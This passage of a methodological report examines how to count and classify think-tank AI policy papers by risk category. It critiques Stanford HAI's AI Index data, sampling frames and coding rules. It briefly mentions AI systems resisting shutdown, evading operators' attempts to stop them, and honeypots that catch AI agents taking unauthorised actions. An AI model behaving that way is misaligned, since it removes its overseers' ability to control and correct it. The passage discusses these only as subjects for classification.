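The bottom row is hard to believe, because it would mean that 55 organisations published nothing mainly about disinformation or deepfakes in 2022, a year of congressional elections. The coders more likely filed such papers under democracy, whose keywords include elections. HAI did not explain in its method notes whether people or software applied the keywords, or how often two coders agreed on a label.

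### Results

The 55 organisations published 273 policy papers on AI in 2020, 210 in 2021 and 284 in 2022. The total fell 23% in 2021, which Stanford HAI called a slight fall, and in 2022 it was only 4% higher than in 2020. Stanford HAI reported that the total had grown 3.2 times since 2018, which implies about 89 papers in that year. Most of the growth therefore came before 2021.

The 2022 total averages about five papers per organisation, which is low for a list that includes RAND and Brookings. The requirement that papers make recommendations would explain some of this, since it excludes documents such as CSET's translations. HAI may also have missed papers.

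The leading topics changed with every edition:

- For 2019 and 2020 combined, they were innovation and technology, international affairs and international security, and industry and regulation. Topics related to ethics appeared mostly as secondary ones.
- For 2021, they were privacy, safety and security, then innovation and technology, then ethics.
- For 2022, they were industry and regulation (107), innovation and technology (90), and government and public administration (82). Privacy, safety and security came fourth, with 59.

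The counts only weakly support reading these rankings as a rise and fall of interest in AI's harms. Privacy, safety and security dropped from first place in 2021 to fourth in 2022, but it can have lost at most four primary labels, because no topic had more than 63 in 2021. Other topics overtook it because they grew, with industry and regulation gaining at least 44 labels in 2022.

Changes in labelling may explain part of that growth. In the 2021 chart, the primary and secondary counts add up to 997 labels for 210 papers, or 4.7 per paper. The printed counts for 2022 add up to 931 labels for 284 papers, or 3.3 per paper. A drop of almost a third in one year looks more like coders using labels more sparingly than papers becoming narrower. HAI reported no change of method.

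The two explanations are hard to separate for government and public administration. Stanford HAI noted that in 2021 this was more often a secondary topic than a primary one. In 2022 it was the third most common primary topic. The list of organisations was the same in both years, so new entrants cannot have caused the jump. Some of the increase may be real, because Congress passed nine AI-related bills in 2022 after passing three in each of the previous four years. But the same pattern would have appeared if coders had begun to treat government as a main focus rather than a side issue.

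The first change in ranking, between the 2021 and 2022 editions, is even less informative because HAI also lengthened its list of organisations and compared a two-year total with a single year. The topic of international affairs and international security fell out of the top three, but the published figures don't show whether think tanks had become less interested in it.

### Papers or labels

Unless the topic chart covers more papers than the annual total does, HAI gave some papers more than one primary topic, although the phrase "main focus" suggests one per paper. The four leading topics of 2022 together have 338 primary labels, 54 more than the number of papers. All the printed primary counts add up to 551, or 1.9 per paper.

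Each topic's share therefore depends on whether it is calculated from papers or from primary labels. Privacy, safety and security is a primary label on 59 papers, which is 21% of the 284 papers but 11% of the 551 primary labels. The industry and regulation topic accounts for 38% of papers and 19% of labels.

Both calculations are correct. The first gives the proportion of papers that had privacy, safety and security as a main focus. The second gives the topic's share of all the main-focus labels that coders recorded. Adding up shares of the first kind is misleading because a paper can have more than one main focus. The three leading topics add up to 98% of papers, which could suggest that the other 14 have almost none, although they have 272 labels. Across all the topics, the shares of papers add up to 194%. Stanford HAI avoided the problem by printing the counts without percentages.

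### Fitting the topics to the four categories

The table below assigns each topic to the risk category it fits best. The shares are calculated from the 2022 counts as a proportion of the 551 primary labels. They are illustrative and are not HAI's findings.

| Category | Topics assigned to it | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms | Privacy, safety and security; ethics; equity and inclusion; democracy; justice and law enforcement; communications and media | 170 | 31% |
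| Competitiveness | Industry and regulation; innovation and technology; workforce and labour; education and skills | 235 | 43% |
| National security | International affairs and international security | 34 | 6% |
| Frontier catastrophic risk | None | 0 | 0% |
| No clear category | Government and public administration; health and biological sciences; physical sciences; energy and environment; social and behavioural sciences; humanities | 112 | 20% |

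None of these shares is very reliable. Competitiveness ranks first only because it includes industry and regulation, which is the largest topic and one of the worst fits. That topic covers antitrust cases and safety rules for self-driving cars, which may have nothing to do with a country's position in AI. Its keyword "competition" is listed with antitrust and mergers, so it probably refers to competition between firms, not countries. Moving this topic to the last row would cut competitiveness from 43% to 23%.

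The workforce and labour category also mixes papers about competitiveness, such as one on attracting foreign engineers, with papers about other concerns, such as one on clerks who lose their jobs to software.

Papers on present harms are spread across several topics. A brief on benefit-fraud software that wrongly flags immigrant families could fall under equity and inclusion, or under government and public administration, which has "government benefits" among its keywords. If it fell under the second, it would not count toward the present-harms total. A study of a biased hospital algorithm might be under health. The present-harms total may also include papers on other risks. It counts the privacy, safety and security topic, which includes hacking, so some of that topic's 59 papers may deal with foreign intelligence services. Moving the whole topic to national security would raise that category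 from 6% to 17% and lower present harms from 31% to 20%.

The 6% for national security looks too low for a list that includes RAND, CSET, CNAS and CSIS. Some of their security work is probably counted under other topics. For instance, a paper on export controls for AI chips matches "supply chain" under industry and regulation as well as "international trade" and "national security" under international affairs. The international affairs topic also includes papers that are not about national security, such as studies of AI in humanitarian aid.

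The count for frontier catastrophic risk is zero entirely because of the choice of topics. No keyword refers to catastrophe, extinction or biological weapons. The closest is "human control", which is in the same topic as GDPR, consumer protection and encryption. A paper on whether future AI systems could resist being shut down would get the same label as a paper on website consent forms. Autonomous weapons, which also raise questions of human control, are under international affairs and international security.

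Other papers on catastrophic risk could have fallen under almost any topic. A paper on making AI systems pursue human goals matches "human values" under ethics, and one on understanding how models reach their outputs matches "interpretability", also under ethics. A proposal for compulsory testing of the most capable models matches "technical standards" under industry and regulation. A warning about AI-designed viruses could count as national security or biomedical research. If RAND's 2025 paper on extinction risk had come out in 2022, it would have fitted several topics without standing out in any of them.

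The number of papers on catastrophic risk could therefore be lower or higher than the 59 listed under privacy, safety and security. Perhaps none of those 59 dealt with it, while dozens of papers under other topics did.

All these failures come from sorting papers by subject rather than by the risk they address. A paper about AI in schools may address the risk that chatbots harm children, or the risk that American pupils fall behind Chinese ones. The subject is education in both cases, but the first risk belongs under present harms and the second under competitiveness. To fix this, someone would have to reread the 284 papers with a codebook that classifies each one by the risk it addresses. Splitting the topics more finely would not solve the problem.

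### After 2022

HAI did not continue the series. The contents list of the 2024 edition's policy chapter includes legislation, national strategies, regulation and public investment, but no section on policy papers. The policy chapters of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) don't have one either.

The 2026 edition's closest equivalent to the policy-paper series is a count of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. It shows which experts Congress heard from rather than what organisations wrote. From 2017 to 2025, general AI governance drew the most witnesses (113), followed by national security and defence (74). Catastrophic risk is again not among the 12 subject areas. A witness who warned about losing control of AI would probably have come under general AI governance. Think tanks have no group of their own either, and presumably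 belong with civil society and nonprofits under "other", which supplied 38% of witnesses in the Congress that began in 2025.

The Index's counts of policy papers quickly went out of date. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, after nearly all the papers in the last count had appeared. The number of witnesses at AI hearings then rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023. Members of Congress proposed 181 AI-related bills in 2023, according to Stanford HAI, up from 88 the year before. Think tanks very likely changed what they wrote about as well, but the Index no longer counted policy papers.

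A brief search found no later count that sorts think-tank papers on AI by risk, although one may exist. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's comparison of AI ethics and AI safety is more recent, but it covers academic research, not policy papers. The Index series therefore remains the main direct count of American policy papers on AI, and it ends in 2022. Claims about how much think tanks now write on each kind of risk have to rest on small samples or impressions.

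## Choosing which institutions and documents to count

Anyone who wants a newer count than Stanford HAI's has to build a new sampling frame. Researchers can pick institutes by hand, search a database of policy documents, or start from the reading lists that parliamentary staff compile. The choice strongly affects the count for frontier catastrophic risk, because a few small institutes write much of the work on it.

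### Lists picked by hand

The compiler of a hand-picked list chooses the institutes, visits their websites and collects every paper that qualifies. This method works well for small institutes and for any language the compiler can read. It misses institutes the compiler has never heard of or doesn't regard as think tanks. For example, Stanford HAI's list of 55 organisations included none that works mainly on frontier catastrophic risk.

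Using a published ranking can make the list depend less on the compiler's own judgement. The best known came from the Think Tanks and Civil Societies Program, which James McGann ran. But institutions rank highly partly because of their reputation, which takes years to build, and most institutes that specialise in advanced AI are young.

### Policy-document databases

Overton, a commercial index launched in 2019, is the main alternative to compiling a list by hand. It holds more than 22 million documents from over 2,700 sources. A source is a website, not an organisation, so a research centre that publishes on its university's main site might not appear separately.

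Overton defines a policy document as one written primarily for or by policymakers and published by a policy-focused source. This is broader than Stanford HAI's test because the document doesn't have to recommend anything.

Most documents in the Overton index come from governments. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 17.5 million documents that Overton held in June 2025. Think tanks made up 1,244 of the 2,534 sources but supplied only 6.0% of the documents. That is still about a million documents, far more than anyone could collect by hand.

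The index leans heavily towards rich, English-speaking countries. Murat and colleagues found that 67.1% of the documents were in English and 40.0% came from the United States, while Asia, Africa and Latin America were underrepresented. Overton says in *How international are your sources?* that think tanks cluster in London, Washington, New York and Brussels, which partly explains the imbalance. It also acknowledges that it sometimes misses an important source because its staff don't know how a particular country's system works.

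Overton's software also assigns topics only to documents in certain languages, including English, French and Spanish. A researcher who used those topics to find papers on AI would miss papers that Overton holds in other languages. In addition to topics, the software assigns each document to one or more of 18 broad subject areas, taken from a scheme that newspapers use to file articles. None of the 18 is AI or catastrophic risk, so a coder would still have to sort the papers.

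Overton may miss small institutes altogether. It judges whether an organisation is policy-focused largely by how often governments cite it, which favours institutes that officials already know. Users can ask Overton to add a source, but only if they notice that it is missing.

The index has also grown too fast for simple comparisons over time. It held about 4.5 million documents in September 2021, roughly a quarter of the number in June 2025. Szomszor and Adie (2022), in *Overton*, warn that growth in the index shows how many documents can be found online, rather than how many organisations publish. Adie founded Overton and the company's owner paid for the study, so the warning runs against the company's interest. Searches for AI papers from the same year could return very different totals if run three years apart.

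### What the 2026 policy-knowledge study did with Overton

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim and colleagues, August 2026) covers more than 1.8 million American documents published between January 1998 and September 2021 by 231 think tanks and 105 government bodies. It traces which documents cited each other and which cited scientific publications.

Think tanks were important suppliers of research to government. The government bodies cited other policy documents about 81,000 times. Cited documents with no scientific references came mostly from other government bodies, while those that cited at least one scientific publication came most often from think tanks.

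When Democrats controlled the House, the odds that a congressional committee document cited a left-leaning think tank were about 51% higher, and the odds that it cited a right-leaning one were about 20% lower. Think tanks also favored their own side. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, and they became more insular over the period. Right-leaning think tanks cited one another a little more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. Citations were less partisan when both the citing and cited documents drew on science, although Kim and colleagues could not establish that science was the cause.

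One common way to build a list is to start with a few familiar institutes and add those they cite. Because of this partisanship, the list would probably stay mostly within one political camp. If the two camps write about different risks, each risk's share of the papers would also be skewed.

Kim and colleagues adopted McGann's definition of a think tank and applied it broadly. Their list includes the American Civil Liberties Union, the consultancy Accenture and several grantmakers, including the Ford, Gates and Hewlett foundations and Open Philanthropy. Using the list to test whether Open Philanthropy's money shapes research would mean counting the donor as one of the institutes. The list also includes the Future of Life Institute but omits CSET, even though CSET was more than two years old when the data ended.

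The study did not sort documents by risk, and its data ends before ChatGPT, but it includes a useful check for anyone measuring a trend. To test whether growing polarization simply reflected new organisations entering the database, Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis without citations involving the newcomers and got nearly the same trend. A count of AI papers could likewise calculate each year's shares twice, once for all institutes and once for those in the data from the start.

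### Reading lists

The European Parliamentary Research Service publishes collections of links under the title "What Think Tanks are thinking". Its June 2023 edition, *Artificial intelligence [What Think Tanks are thinking]*, offers reports and commentaries from "some major international think tanks and research institutes", and its March 2024 edition is described in the same words. The description doesn't cover how staff chose the institutes or papers, so the share of listed papers that address a given risk can't be generalised to think tanks as a whole. The word "major" suggests that small institutes have little chance of being included.

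The timing of these lists follows Parliament's work. The December 2023 edition (Grajewski, 2023) appeared a week after Parliament and the Council of the EU agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The June edition discussed Parliament's position on the same law. Lists published at such times probably include a disproportionate number of papers on regulation.

The Council of the EU's *Think Tank Review* is a monthly selection of papers from think tanks across the world, limited to those related to the EU. Its 142nd issue, in June 2026, covered a proposed second Chips Act as a tool for Europe's economic independence, which belongs under competitiveness. A paper on how American courts should treat harm from chatbots would be unlikely to appear, however good it was.

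Reading lists are evidence of what parliamentary and Council staff consider worth reading, which is closer to influence than a count of publications is. They are also short enough for a coder to read every paper in full, but they are poor evidence of what think tanks produce.

### Searching by keyword

Whatever the frame, a keyword search is the easiest way to find the relevant papers in it. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such a search can distort a count. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, for documents that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437.

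Many of the 3,437 search results had nothing to do with the subject, because authors also use "existential risk" for a threat to one patient or one industry. To remove these, Jehn and colleagues linked documents with similar reference lists and dropped the roughly half that had no connection to the main group. They also dropped very small or weakly connected groups, and others that most of the researchers judged irrelevant. They kept 1,105 documents, or 32%, so a count of the raw search results would have made the field look about three times as large.

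The filter also discarded some relevant work. When Jehn and colleagues looked through the unconnected documents by hand, they found Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 paper on whether AI poses an existential risk.

Other relevant work did not appear in the search results. One of Jehn's own papers, on using seaweed as food after a nuclear war, contains neither term. Many AI safety researchers publish on internet forums that OpenAlex doesn't cover. Research on nuclear war, asteroids and the collapse of ecosystems was scarce in the results, partly because those fields had their own vocabulary long before the two terms became common in the 2000s.

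About a quarter of each year's publications in the study focus on AI. Because the study omits research that doesn't use a particular vocabulary, AI's share of all research on global catastrophes must be smaller. Jehn and colleagues cite an earlier study of the United Nations' digital library in which 69% of the mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war.

A keyword search of policy papers on AI would have similar problems. It would pick up a report on military procurement that uses the phrase "catastrophic risk" only once, in its introduction. It could miss a report from the US-based Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) on "honeypots", decoys that catch AI agents taking unauthorised actions, because the report's summary describes the danger as an "insider threat" and does not mention catastrophe. A search for "artificial intelligence" could also miss work on present harms,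 because some authors write about "algorithms" or "automated decisions" instead. It is safer to search for a wide range of terms and have a coder discard the irrelevant results.

### Which institutes qualify

IAPS and GovAI are the most important borderline cases. Both meet the ordinary definition of a think tank, but they were set up to study advanced AI, so counting them raises the share for frontier catastrophic risk almost automatically. Counting the Ada Lovelace Institute and AlgorithmWatch also raises the share for present harms, and counting CNAS raises the share for national security. A rule excluding specialists would be fair only if it excluded all five.

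An institute's mission is also an unreliable guide to what its papers are about. IAPS's publications page listed 20 items in late 2026. Judging by their titles and summaries, five concern controls on the export or remote use of AI chips, three concern cyberattacks and defences against them, and only about seven deal mainly with keeping the most capable systems safe or under control. A coder who labelled everything from IAPS as frontier catastrophic risk would get many of the 20 wrong.

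Some institutes, such as the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), are hard to classify as specialists or generalists. CFG's *AI Preparedness* proposes twenty policy options for Europe and considers five possible futures: a slowdown in AI progress, AI systems that automate their own improvement, market concentration, an arms race between the United States and China, and international cooperation. Sensible compilers could disagree about whether CFG is devoted to frontier risk, so it is better to include such institutes and classify their papers individually.

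### Which documents qualify

Stanford HAI counted blog posts, whereas Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left them out. Overton sometimes collects posts that comment on policy but excludes those that mostly contain news or announcements. It began collecting posts fairly recently and is still adding blogs, so its growing coverage could look like a rise in publishing.

Excluding everything labelled "blog" would lose policy advice. In October 2026 the Martens Centre, a centre-right institute in Brussels, published a blog post on how the EU and Canada could cooperate on AI safety. It recommends trusted channels for early warnings and compatible incident reports, and it would pass Stanford HAI's test. Length is no better as a criterion, since CEPS publishes everything from short commentaries to long analyses. The simplest solution is to apply the same test to every document and report short pieces separately.

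Overton always tries to collect testimony, which is one of the most direct forms of policy advice. But legislators choose the subject of a hearing, and witnesses often repeat what they have already published. Testimony is therefore weaker evidence of an institute's own priorities than its reports are, and is best counted separately.

A French translation of an English report is the same paper, and counting both would inflate the totals of institutes that can afford translators. CSET's translations of Chinese documents are separate publications, but they make no recommendations, so they should be left out of a count of policy papers.

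For papers only partly about AI, a strict rule would require AI to be the main subject, while a loose one would accept any mention. The strict rule would probably exclude many papers on semiconductor subsidies and so lower the share for competitiveness. It could also exclude a report on welfare fraud that has one highly critical chapter on faulty software. A reasonable compromise is to count papers with at least one recommendation specifically about AI, which a coder can check quickly.

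Overton treats the language versions and separate parts of a report as one document, so its 17.5 million documents in June 2025 consisted of more than 19.6 million PDF files. Joint publications can still be counted more than once. CEPS, for example, has been working on a report about European defence with three other think tanks. If all four post it on their websites, a count that adds up institutes' publication lists would include it four times. The report should count once in the total, even if each institute gets credit in its own figures.

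**Unpublished commissioned work.** None of these frames can capture studies that a client keeps private. Overton's founder told SMU Libraries in Singapore that the index contains only documents publicly available on the web and that some policy activity will always be secret. The missing studies could change the shares considerably. In an invented example, 60 of 284 public papers (21%) concern national security. If defence ministries hold another 50 such papers, the true share is 33%. Adding those 50 papers would lower the share of a category with 14 public papers and no private ones only from 4.9% to 4.2%. A researcher can ask institutes how many studies they didn't publish, and without those counts should describe the result as a share of public papers.

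### An illustration of how the frame changes the share

Suppose a researcher starts with 284 papers, the number Stanford HAI counted for 2022, and 14 of them concern frontier catastrophic risk. The researcher then adds a few specialist institutes with 40 papers, 35 of them on that risk. All of these figures except the 284 are invented.

| Illustrative frame | Papers | On frontier catastrophic risk | Share |
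|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 284 | 14 | 5% |
| With specialist institutes, 35 of whose 40 papers are on this risk | 324 | 49 | 15% |
| With specialist institutes, 20 of whose 40 papers are on this risk | 324 | 34 | 10% |
| With the 35-of-40 specialists and 60 papers from institutes focused on present harms | 384 | 49 | 13% |

Adding the specialists triples the share, even though the institutes on the original list have written no more papers on the subject. Someone comparing 5% in one year with 15% in a later year could easily mistake the effect of the longer list for a change in think tanks' priorities.

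In the third row, only half of the specialists' papers concern catastrophic risk, which is closer to the pattern at IAPS, and the share doubles instead of tripling. This difference is why it matters to read the papers. The fourth row adds institutes that specialise in present harms, and the share falls slightly.

### When to use a broad or a narrow frame

A broad frame includes specialist institutes of every kind, and as many countries and languages as coders can handle. It is the right choice for estimating how much policy research exists on each risk. A grantmaker who wants to know whether catastrophic risk is neglected needs this estimate, because a good paper from GovAI is as much a part of the literature as one from Brookings. But nobody has a complete list of small institutes, and new ones appear every year, often in whatever field donors currently favour. Part of any trend will therefore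 come from changes in which institutes are counted.

A narrow frame includes only established institutes with a wide remit and keeps the list fixed. It can be used to test whether concern about a risk has spread beyond specialists. If Brookings, RAND and CEPS all begin to write about loss of control over AI, that is better evidence of wider acceptance than a dozen new papers from IAPS. Because the list is fixed, it can also show whether the same institutes published fewer papers on present harms as they took up catastrophic risk, which bears on the dispute over distraction. A narrow frame will understate the total work on any subject that specialists dominate.

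Researchers can collect the broad set, record what kind of institute each paper came from, and publish the shares with and without the specialists. In the illustration, they would report both 5% and 15% and list the institutes behind each figure.

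## Drawing the lines between the four categories

Once researchers have chosen which papers to count, they need a codebook to tell the four categories apart. This is harder than the definitions suggest, because the categories overlap. Researchers can sort a paper by the harm it describes, the scale of that harm, its cause, its timing, the paper's policy recommendations or its stated motive. Two careful coders who use different rules will often label the same paper differently.

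### Six rules and one paper

Suppose a paper warns that terrorists could use a freely downloadable Chinese AI model to make a virus that kills tens of thousands of people. It recommends tighter limits on chip sales to China and says in its introduction that the United States must not lose its lead in AI. Each of these parts is common in the literature.

| Rule | What the coder looks for | Category of the invented paper |
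|---|---|---|
| Harm described | The damage the authors warn about | National security or frontier catastrophic risk |
| Scale | The number of victims or the cost | Frontier catastrophic risk |
| Cause | Who or what brings the harm about | National security, because terrorists do it |
| Timing | Whether the harm is already happening | Not present harms, but any of the other three |
| Recommended policy | The danger the main proposal would reduce | Competitiveness or national security |
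| Stated motive | Why the authors say the subject matters | Competitiveness |

Three of the rules pick three different categories, and the other three can't settle on one.

**Scale** seems the most objective rule, but coders often have to guess at it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) ranks risks by severity, from harm to individuals up to existential risks, from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Catastrophic risks rank below existential ones because recovery remains possible. In *Converging Risks*, FAS measures harm by its magnitude, how soon it comes, how long it lasts, and how deeply it affects political, economic and social systems. Many papers give no numbers, and a threshold such as California's 50 deaths can put two slightly different guesses in different categories. Scale also doesn't help with competitiveness, because losing a market causes no casualties.

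**Cause** can separate papers that look alike. Daniel Remler limits *Red Lines*, his CNAS report on Chinese AI, to risks that flow from Communist Party rule. He leaves uncontrolled behaviour by AI systems mostly to other researchers, since it may not be unique to Chinese systems. An April 2026 article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks also discusses Chinese models, but the first problem it raises is that the global supply chain for AI software is hard to audit, whoever wrote the software. Classifying by cause would treat Remler's subject as the risk from a rival state and the article's first problem as a weakness of the technology.

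Classifying by **recommended policy** gives the coder something definite to read, because policy papers must contain recommendations. But one measure can serve several purposes. Remler wants the US Commerce Department to assess Chinese models within 72 hours of release. FAS wants the same department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to do more testing for dangerous capabilities in general. The tests might be almost identical, and the coder could tell only from the reasons given for them that one paper is about China and the other about catastrophe.

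**Stated motive** is the weakest rule, because authors can choose a motive to suit their readers. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), is subtitled "Managing AI Risks to Drive American Leadership". A coder who went by motive would file it under competitiveness, though its policies would probably place it in another category. In February 2026, FAS published a proposal for a national AI laboratory "to support the administration's AI agenda". Three months later, in *Converging Risks*, it cited the same proposed laboratory as a possible way to test AI for dangerous capabilities.

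### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

AI-assisted biological weapons fit the definitions of both national security risk and frontier catastrophic risk. Remler lists them with military threats. He worries that hostile states and armed groups can use the capable but weakly safeguarded models that Chinese developers release. FAS describes much the same danger as a global risk.

One way to decide is to ask whom the authors want to protect. Another is to replace the named adversary with an unnamed one and check whether the argument still holds. Remler says the most significant risks are products of China's political system, so most of his argument would no longer hold, and national security is the better label for it. The argument in *Converging Risks* would still hold because it doesn't depend on any one country. The test is less helpful for Remler's passages on armed groups, who could misuse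 any downloadable model with weak safeguards, wherever it came from.

A codebook must also define "the most capable AI systems". In 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe published a risk index for AI-enabled biological tools. These tools are often specialised programs for biologists and are far less capable in general than a leading chatbot. A coder who read the phrase strictly would exclude a paper about them from frontier catastrophic risk, even if it warned of a pandemic. It seems more sensible to count a system as frontier if it is among the most capable at the dangerous task.

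Cyberattacks are even harder to classify because they range from stolen passwords to failed power grids. Theft from ordinary people belongs under present harms, and attacks on a government or its infrastructure belong under national security. Frontier catastrophic risk should be reserved for papers arguing that highly capable AI could cause damage on a very large scale. A monetary threshold would be a poor way to draw this line. FAS cites an estimate that the NotPetya malware, which spread around the world in 2017, cost more than $10 billion. An AI-driven attack that cost as much would be more than ten times California's threshold of $1 billion, but many readers would hesitate to call it a catastrophe.

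Espionage needs its own instruction. Remler classifies cyber operations by their main purpose, putting offensive operations with military force and cyber-espionage with information and influence. He concedes that a single operation can serve all his categories.

### Chip export controls

Papers on chip exports can fit under either competitiveness or national security. Remler notes that American officials have justified export controls on military and intelligence grounds, while programmes that promote American technology abroad have focused on commercial competition. Not every author keeps to that division, which makes these papers harder to classify.

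*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises policymakers for conflating AI leadership with national security, which creates a nearly irresistible argument against regulation. Companies also combine the two. The paper quotes Amazon's advice to the US government that technological dynamism and open markets best serve both economic and security interests.

The competitiveness tradition mixed economic and military concerns long before AI. *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?* (Ulnicane, 2022) explains that this tradition depicts technology as a contest whose winner gains political, military and economic superiority. American governments invested heavily after Soviet successes in space in the late 1950s and again when Japan seemed to be pulling ahead in the 1980s. A mention of military power is therefore not enough to move a paper out of the competitiveness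 category. Ulnicane also cites the economist Paul Krugman's objection that countries don't compete as companies do, and that one country can gain from another's advances. If Krugman is right, some competitiveness papers describe a danger that doesn't exist. Coders should still record the danger a paper describes, because also judging whether it is real would produce a very different count.

Recent papers are just as mixed. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* begins with the theft of American technology, an economic injury. It then alleges that in April 2026 Iran attacked American forces with weapons whose Chinese AI depended on stolen technology. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* is a British institute's brief on the US intelligence agencies' yearly report. It describes AI as a multiplier of adversaries' power and repeats the report's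 call for the United States to keep its lead in AI and chip manufacturing.

Remler moved closer to the line between national security and competitiveness over the summer. The six recommendations in *Red Lines* are mostly about testing Chinese models and sharing information on them. In an August commentary published by CNAS (2026), he proposed to "go on offense" against China's AI developers, both to reduce the risks and to maintain America's edge. The danger he described had hardly changed, but the August proposal belongs under competitiveness about as much as under national security.

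The coder's most useful question is what the authors fear the chips would do. A paper belongs under national security if they fear better weapons or spying, and under competitiveness if they fear lost sales or a stronger foreign industry. It belongs under frontier catastrophic risk if they want to limit chips so that fewer developers anywhere can build dangerous systems.

### Military accidents

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack that was not happening, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, disregarded the alarm. FAS uses the case to show how misread signals can lead towards nuclear war. Suppose an advanced AI system gave such an alarm and the officers believed it. Millions could die, but the case would fall outside frontier catastrophic risk, which covers harm through misuse or loss of human control, because nobody misused the system and the officers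 were in command throughout.

FAS adopts the definition of "loss of control" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A false alarm does not meet this definition. But FAS also describes a weaker process, in which officers gradually lose control because machines produce recommendations faster than anyone can question them. A codebook that used the weaker sense would move many papers on military decision-making out of the national security category.

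Older schemes avoid the problem because they have no such category. Arda (2024) describes two in *Taxonomy to Regulation*. RAND's, from 2018, divides the risks of military AI into ethical, operational and strategic ones, so the imagined false alarm would be operational in cause and strategic in effect. The other, from a United Nations disarmament institute, separates faults in the technology from dangers to global security, namely miscalculation, escalation and proliferation.

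A workable rule is to ask whether the system acted against its operators. A paper belongs under national security if it describes a system that made a mistake and people who trusted it too much. It belongs under frontier catastrophic risk if the system pursued aims its operators did not give it, or evaded their attempts to stop it. A paper about an accidental nuclear war started by very capable AI should get both labels. If the codebook allows only one, national security fits the definitions better, though it doesn't reflect the scale of the harm.

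### Eight publications under two rules

The table sorts eight publications from 2025 and 2026 by their stated harm and by the danger their recommendations would most directly reduce. The labels for *Red Lines* and *Converging Risks* are based on the reports' arguments and recommendations. The other labels are provisional because they are based on titles and summaries.

| Publication | Institute | By stated harm | By recommended policy |
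|---|---|---|---|
| *Red Lines* (June 2026) | CNAS, US | National security | National security |
| *Converging Risks* (May 2026) | FAS, US | Frontier catastrophic risk | Frontier catastrophic risk |
| Report on honeypots for AI agents | IAPS, US | National security | Frontier catastrophic risk |
| *Tracking AI Chips* | CSET, US | National security | Competitiveness or national security |
| *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* (2026) | Brookings, US | Present harms | Present harms |
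| *Mapping the AI Economy* (2025) | Brookings, US | Competitiveness | Competitiveness |
| Brief on the US threat assessment (2026) | BISI, UK | National security | Competitiveness |
| Post on EU-Canada cooperation (October 2026) | Martens Centre, Belgium | Frontier catastrophic risk | Present harms or frontier catastrophic risk |

Four of the eight publications keep the same label under both rules, two clearly change, and for the other two the policy rule allows more than one label. National security includes four of the eight when they are classified by stated harm, but only one or two when they are classified by recommended policy. The eight are examples and not a representative sample, so these shares can't be generalized to think tanks as a whole, but they show how much a category's size can depend on the rule.

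The IAPS report changes category because it calls the danger an "insider threat", a term that normally refers to disloyal employees, while its decoys are meant to catch AI agents. Like the IAPS report, FAS compares a capable AI system with broad permissions to an employee who has passwords and knows the organisation from the inside. Both therefore describe loss of control as a security problem, although it is still one of the main concerns of catastrophic-risk research.

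In the BISI brief, the danger is a rival state and the proposed remedy is a stronger domestic industry. The Martens Centre post recommends incident reports, which governments could use for a faulty medical chatbot as well as for an AI system that escapes its developer.

The two reports that seem easiest to classify would also get second labels under multi-label coding. Remler's *Red Lines* would add competitiveness, because one of its three groups of risks is economic and includes Chinese industrial dominance. FAS's *Converging Risks* would add national security, because it takes most of its examples of weakness and harm from military settings and recommends independent review of AI in nuclear-adjacent systems. Classifying reports by funder instead of reading them would be unreliable, since Coefficient Giving, which files its RAND grants under risks from advanced AI, also paid for *Red Lines*.

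Classifying a paper mainly by its stated harm is better than classifying it by its recommended policy, because the four categories are kinds of danger. Recording the recommended policy in a separate field takes little work and lets other researchers see which results depend on the choice of rule.

### Translating the MIT risk taxonomy

A researcher might prefer to borrow an established scheme. The most complete is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which Slattery and colleagues classify risks in two ways. The first covers their causes, under three headings:

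- whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about;
- whether the outcome is intentional;
- whether it occurs before or after deployment.

AI systems account for 42% of the risks and humans for 38%. Far more of the risks occur after deployment (62%) than before it (13%).

The second way sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The following translation into the four categories is approximate.

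| MIT domain | Nearest category | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Present harms | Little |
| Privacy and security | Present harms | Attacks on AI systems by foreign spies |
| Misinformation | Present harms | Long-term damage to a shared sense of reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | National security | Fraud; weapons that cause mass harm |
| Human-computer interaction | Present harms | Gradual loss of human control over decisions |
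| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Present harms | Races between developers or states; failures of governance |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Frontier catastrophic risk | Everyday unreliability; the welfare of AI systems |

The Repository has no good equivalent for competitiveness. The nearest subdomain, competitive dynamics, covers the risk that developers or states race one another and release unsafe systems, whereas a typical competitiveness paper is about the risk that its own country will lose the race. A coder who matched the two by name would combine papers with opposite advice.

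Slattery and colleagues use a single subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, which covers both national security and frontier catastrophic risk. They did not record how severe or likely each risk is, so their data can't be used to separate a minor hack from an engineered pandemic. Converting their classification to the four categories also loses much of the detail. The four categories don't record whether a harm was intentional, so a chatbot that misleads a patient by mistake gets the same label as one that a swindler uses to mislead people on purpose.

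The Repository's coders faced the same choice between one label and several. They put each risk in the single most relevant domain, though they acknowledged that many risks span several. One reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team when needed. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would apply the taxonomy consistently, so a researcher who borrowed it would still need to test that.

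### The securitisation literature

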